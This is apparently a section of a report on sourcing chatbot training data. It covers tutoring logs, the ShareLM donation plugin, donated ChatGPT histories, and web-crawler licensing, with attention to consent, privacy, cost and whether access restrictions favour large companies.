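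Smaller companies can also have useful chat logs. Polygence, which arranges online tutoring, had more than 100,000 hours of sessions between students and tutors. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) describes how the company used them to tune a model to teach. Its terms covered this use, and it excluded people who had opted out and removed identifying details about the tutors. Participants also heard at the start of each call that Polygence was recording it. But agreeing to be recorded is different from agreeing to let the recording be used to train a model, and a student who wants to keep a good tutor may hesitate to object to either.

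The tuned model asked better questions than standard models and got students to talk roughly twice as much, but the students in this test were simulations trained on the same sessions. The comparison also doesn't show how a model tuned on synthetic lessons would have done. Google had earlier paid contractors to pretend to be students and found the resulting data too noisy to train on, while synthetic lessons written under experts' guidance did help. Paying people to imitate confused students may therefore be the weakest substitute for real ones.

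A licence gives a developer lawful access but can shut out its rivals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers after signing licensing deals but blocked those of other AI companies. Synthetic prompts avoid these barriers, but they are often based on text that a person typed into WildChat or a forum.

Paid experts are expensive to hire and hard to organise. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. It might run for six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches, and the buyer often discards much of the early data because of quality problems. Buyers have to book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead, and suppliers favour customers with large budgets or famous names. The main advantage of this source over the others, except donation, is that the experts know what they have agreed to.

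### Donating chats as they happen

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) introduces a browser extension that people install to contribute their conversations to a public dataset for open research. ShareGPT's users, by contrast, were sharing a link with friends.

After a user accepts the terms, a banner above any supported chatbot shows that the extension is recording and includes a button to stop it. Each conversation stays on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can reread, rate or delete it. The extension then sends it to a server, where software removes names, addresses and phone numbers before the team publishes it.

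The delay is a good idea because people often realise only afterwards that they have said too much. But once a user has opted in by installing ShareLM, each conversation is uploaded automatically unless they opt out. Someone who installed it in March and no longer notices the banner by June could accidentally publish a conversation about a sister's illness.

ShareLM does more than most datasets for users who later regret sharing their conversations. It gives each user a random identifier, which lets them prove a conversation is theirs and ask for its removal without giving a name. Anyone can also report someone else's conversation for breaking the terms, which ask users not to share identifying or sensitive content. A person who found their own story in a relative's conversation could therefore complain directly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn, however, that somebody has probably already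 saved an older version of the dataset.

The main problem has been finding donors. The ShareLM collection contained over 2.3 million conversations in 2024, but most came from existing datasets such as WildChat, and the team acknowledged that the extension had few users. The extension supported only open models, mainly on demonstration sites. Ten people who tested it found it easy to use, but on average they rated how often they used open models at 2.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time). Most everyday chatbot use is on commercial services, where this version of the extension couldn't record conversations.

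### Donating a ChatGPT history

*Bowling with ChatGPT* avoided that limit by collecting conversations its 300 donors had already had. The researchers chose people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and showed them how to request their history from OpenAI, as the GDPR allows, and upload it to a donation site. The GDPR doesn't normally apply in the United States, where about half the donors lived, but OpenAI lets users there export their histories too.

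Participants received $5 for their conversations and $2 for a survey. They could earn up to $5 more for optional extras, such as uploaded files and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers deliberately did not collect the file with each person's name, email address and phone number. The 300 histories contain 138,231 conversations, so the $5 payments come to about one cent per conversation, excluding the cost of recruiting people and building the site.

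| Average | All WildChat users | 300 heavy WildChat users | 300 donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 1.8 | 418.3 | 460.8 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Days of activity | 2.2 | 333.4 | 714.1 |

The donors had about 250 times as many conversations each as the average WildChat user. Most of that gap comes from the recruitment rule, since only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users would have qualified. Compared with 300 of those heavy users, the donors had only about 10% more conversations. Conversation length is a more meaningful difference. Donors averaged six exchanges with ChatGPT per conversation, which gives a developer many more of the corrections and follow-up questions that WildFeedback's method turns into preference pairs. Some of WildChat's heaviest "users" may also be programs repeatedly sending the same template.

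The donors wrote most of their messages before they had heard of the study, so they had less reason to censor themselves than WildChat's users, who knew before they typed that strangers might read their words. Health was the most common topic in the donated conversations, at about 10%, followed by finance. The donors were still an unusual group. They were mostly men, only four were 65 or over, and all were willing to sell their chat history for a few dollars.

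Donors consented more clearly than people who accept a company's terms, because they could read the existing text before deciding. But few people would reread 460 conversations, and nobody sought consent from the relatives and colleagues who appear in them. The researchers keep the data on secure servers, don't share it, and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. This protects the donors, but it also prevents outside developers from training on the histories. To release the data publicly, the researchers would have to ask the donors again, and some who were happy to help one university would probably refuse.

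### Do the restrictions favour large companies?

Longpre and colleagues argue that academics and non-profit archives have been harmed by a dispute between websites and commercial developers. A site can use robots.txt to bar a named crawler but can't easily use it to allow only research, so some sites now bar all crawlers. Common Crawl, which more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite, has lost access to many sites because AI companies also use its archive. A company that loses access to the same pages can buy a licence, and it still has its users' chats as another source of text.

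Researchers have also struggled to get data from other platforms. Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed 180 researchers and interviewed 19 about the data access that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to provide. Most of those who had applied were still waiting or had been turned down, and the difficulties had widened the gap between rich and poor institutions. The act wouldn't help much with training data, because it covers research into risks to society and Reddit was not a designated platform at the time.

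There is also evidence against the claim. Websites block OpenAI's crawlers the most, and Longpre and colleagues themselves observe that this pattern tends to favour less well-known developers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that models trained only on pages whose robots.txt allowed it currently perform about as well as others, though the researchers could test this only on models small enough for a university to afford. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for a decline in the educational quality of a widely used web collection and found a slight rise.

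Academics have kept some access that companies lack. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of Reddit's AI search, collected posts through the official API this year. *PETLP* points out that EU law gives research organisations a right to mine text they can lawfully access, and that a platform's terms can't override this right. Commercial developers have no such protection. But it's unsettled whether the right covers training a model and then releasing it, and the right doesn't oblige Reddit to approve anyone's application.

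The claim is therefore strongest for new forum posts and weakest for old ones, which remain easy to find. It also leaves out the big companies' largest advantage, which is their chat logs, most of which they have never shared. They would keep that advantage even if every forum reopened its archive.

Teams outside the big companies also still lack fully open human preference data, and Lambert says that many new datasets use a model's judgements instead of people's. This particularly hampers safety researchers, who need to see which answers people preferred if they are studying why chatbots flatter their users. The data stays private mainly because of its price and the suppliers' contracts, not because of consent rules, since the annotators agreed to the work. A small contract costs about as much as replacing SHP would, so a research funder could buy one and insist on the right to publish the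 data.
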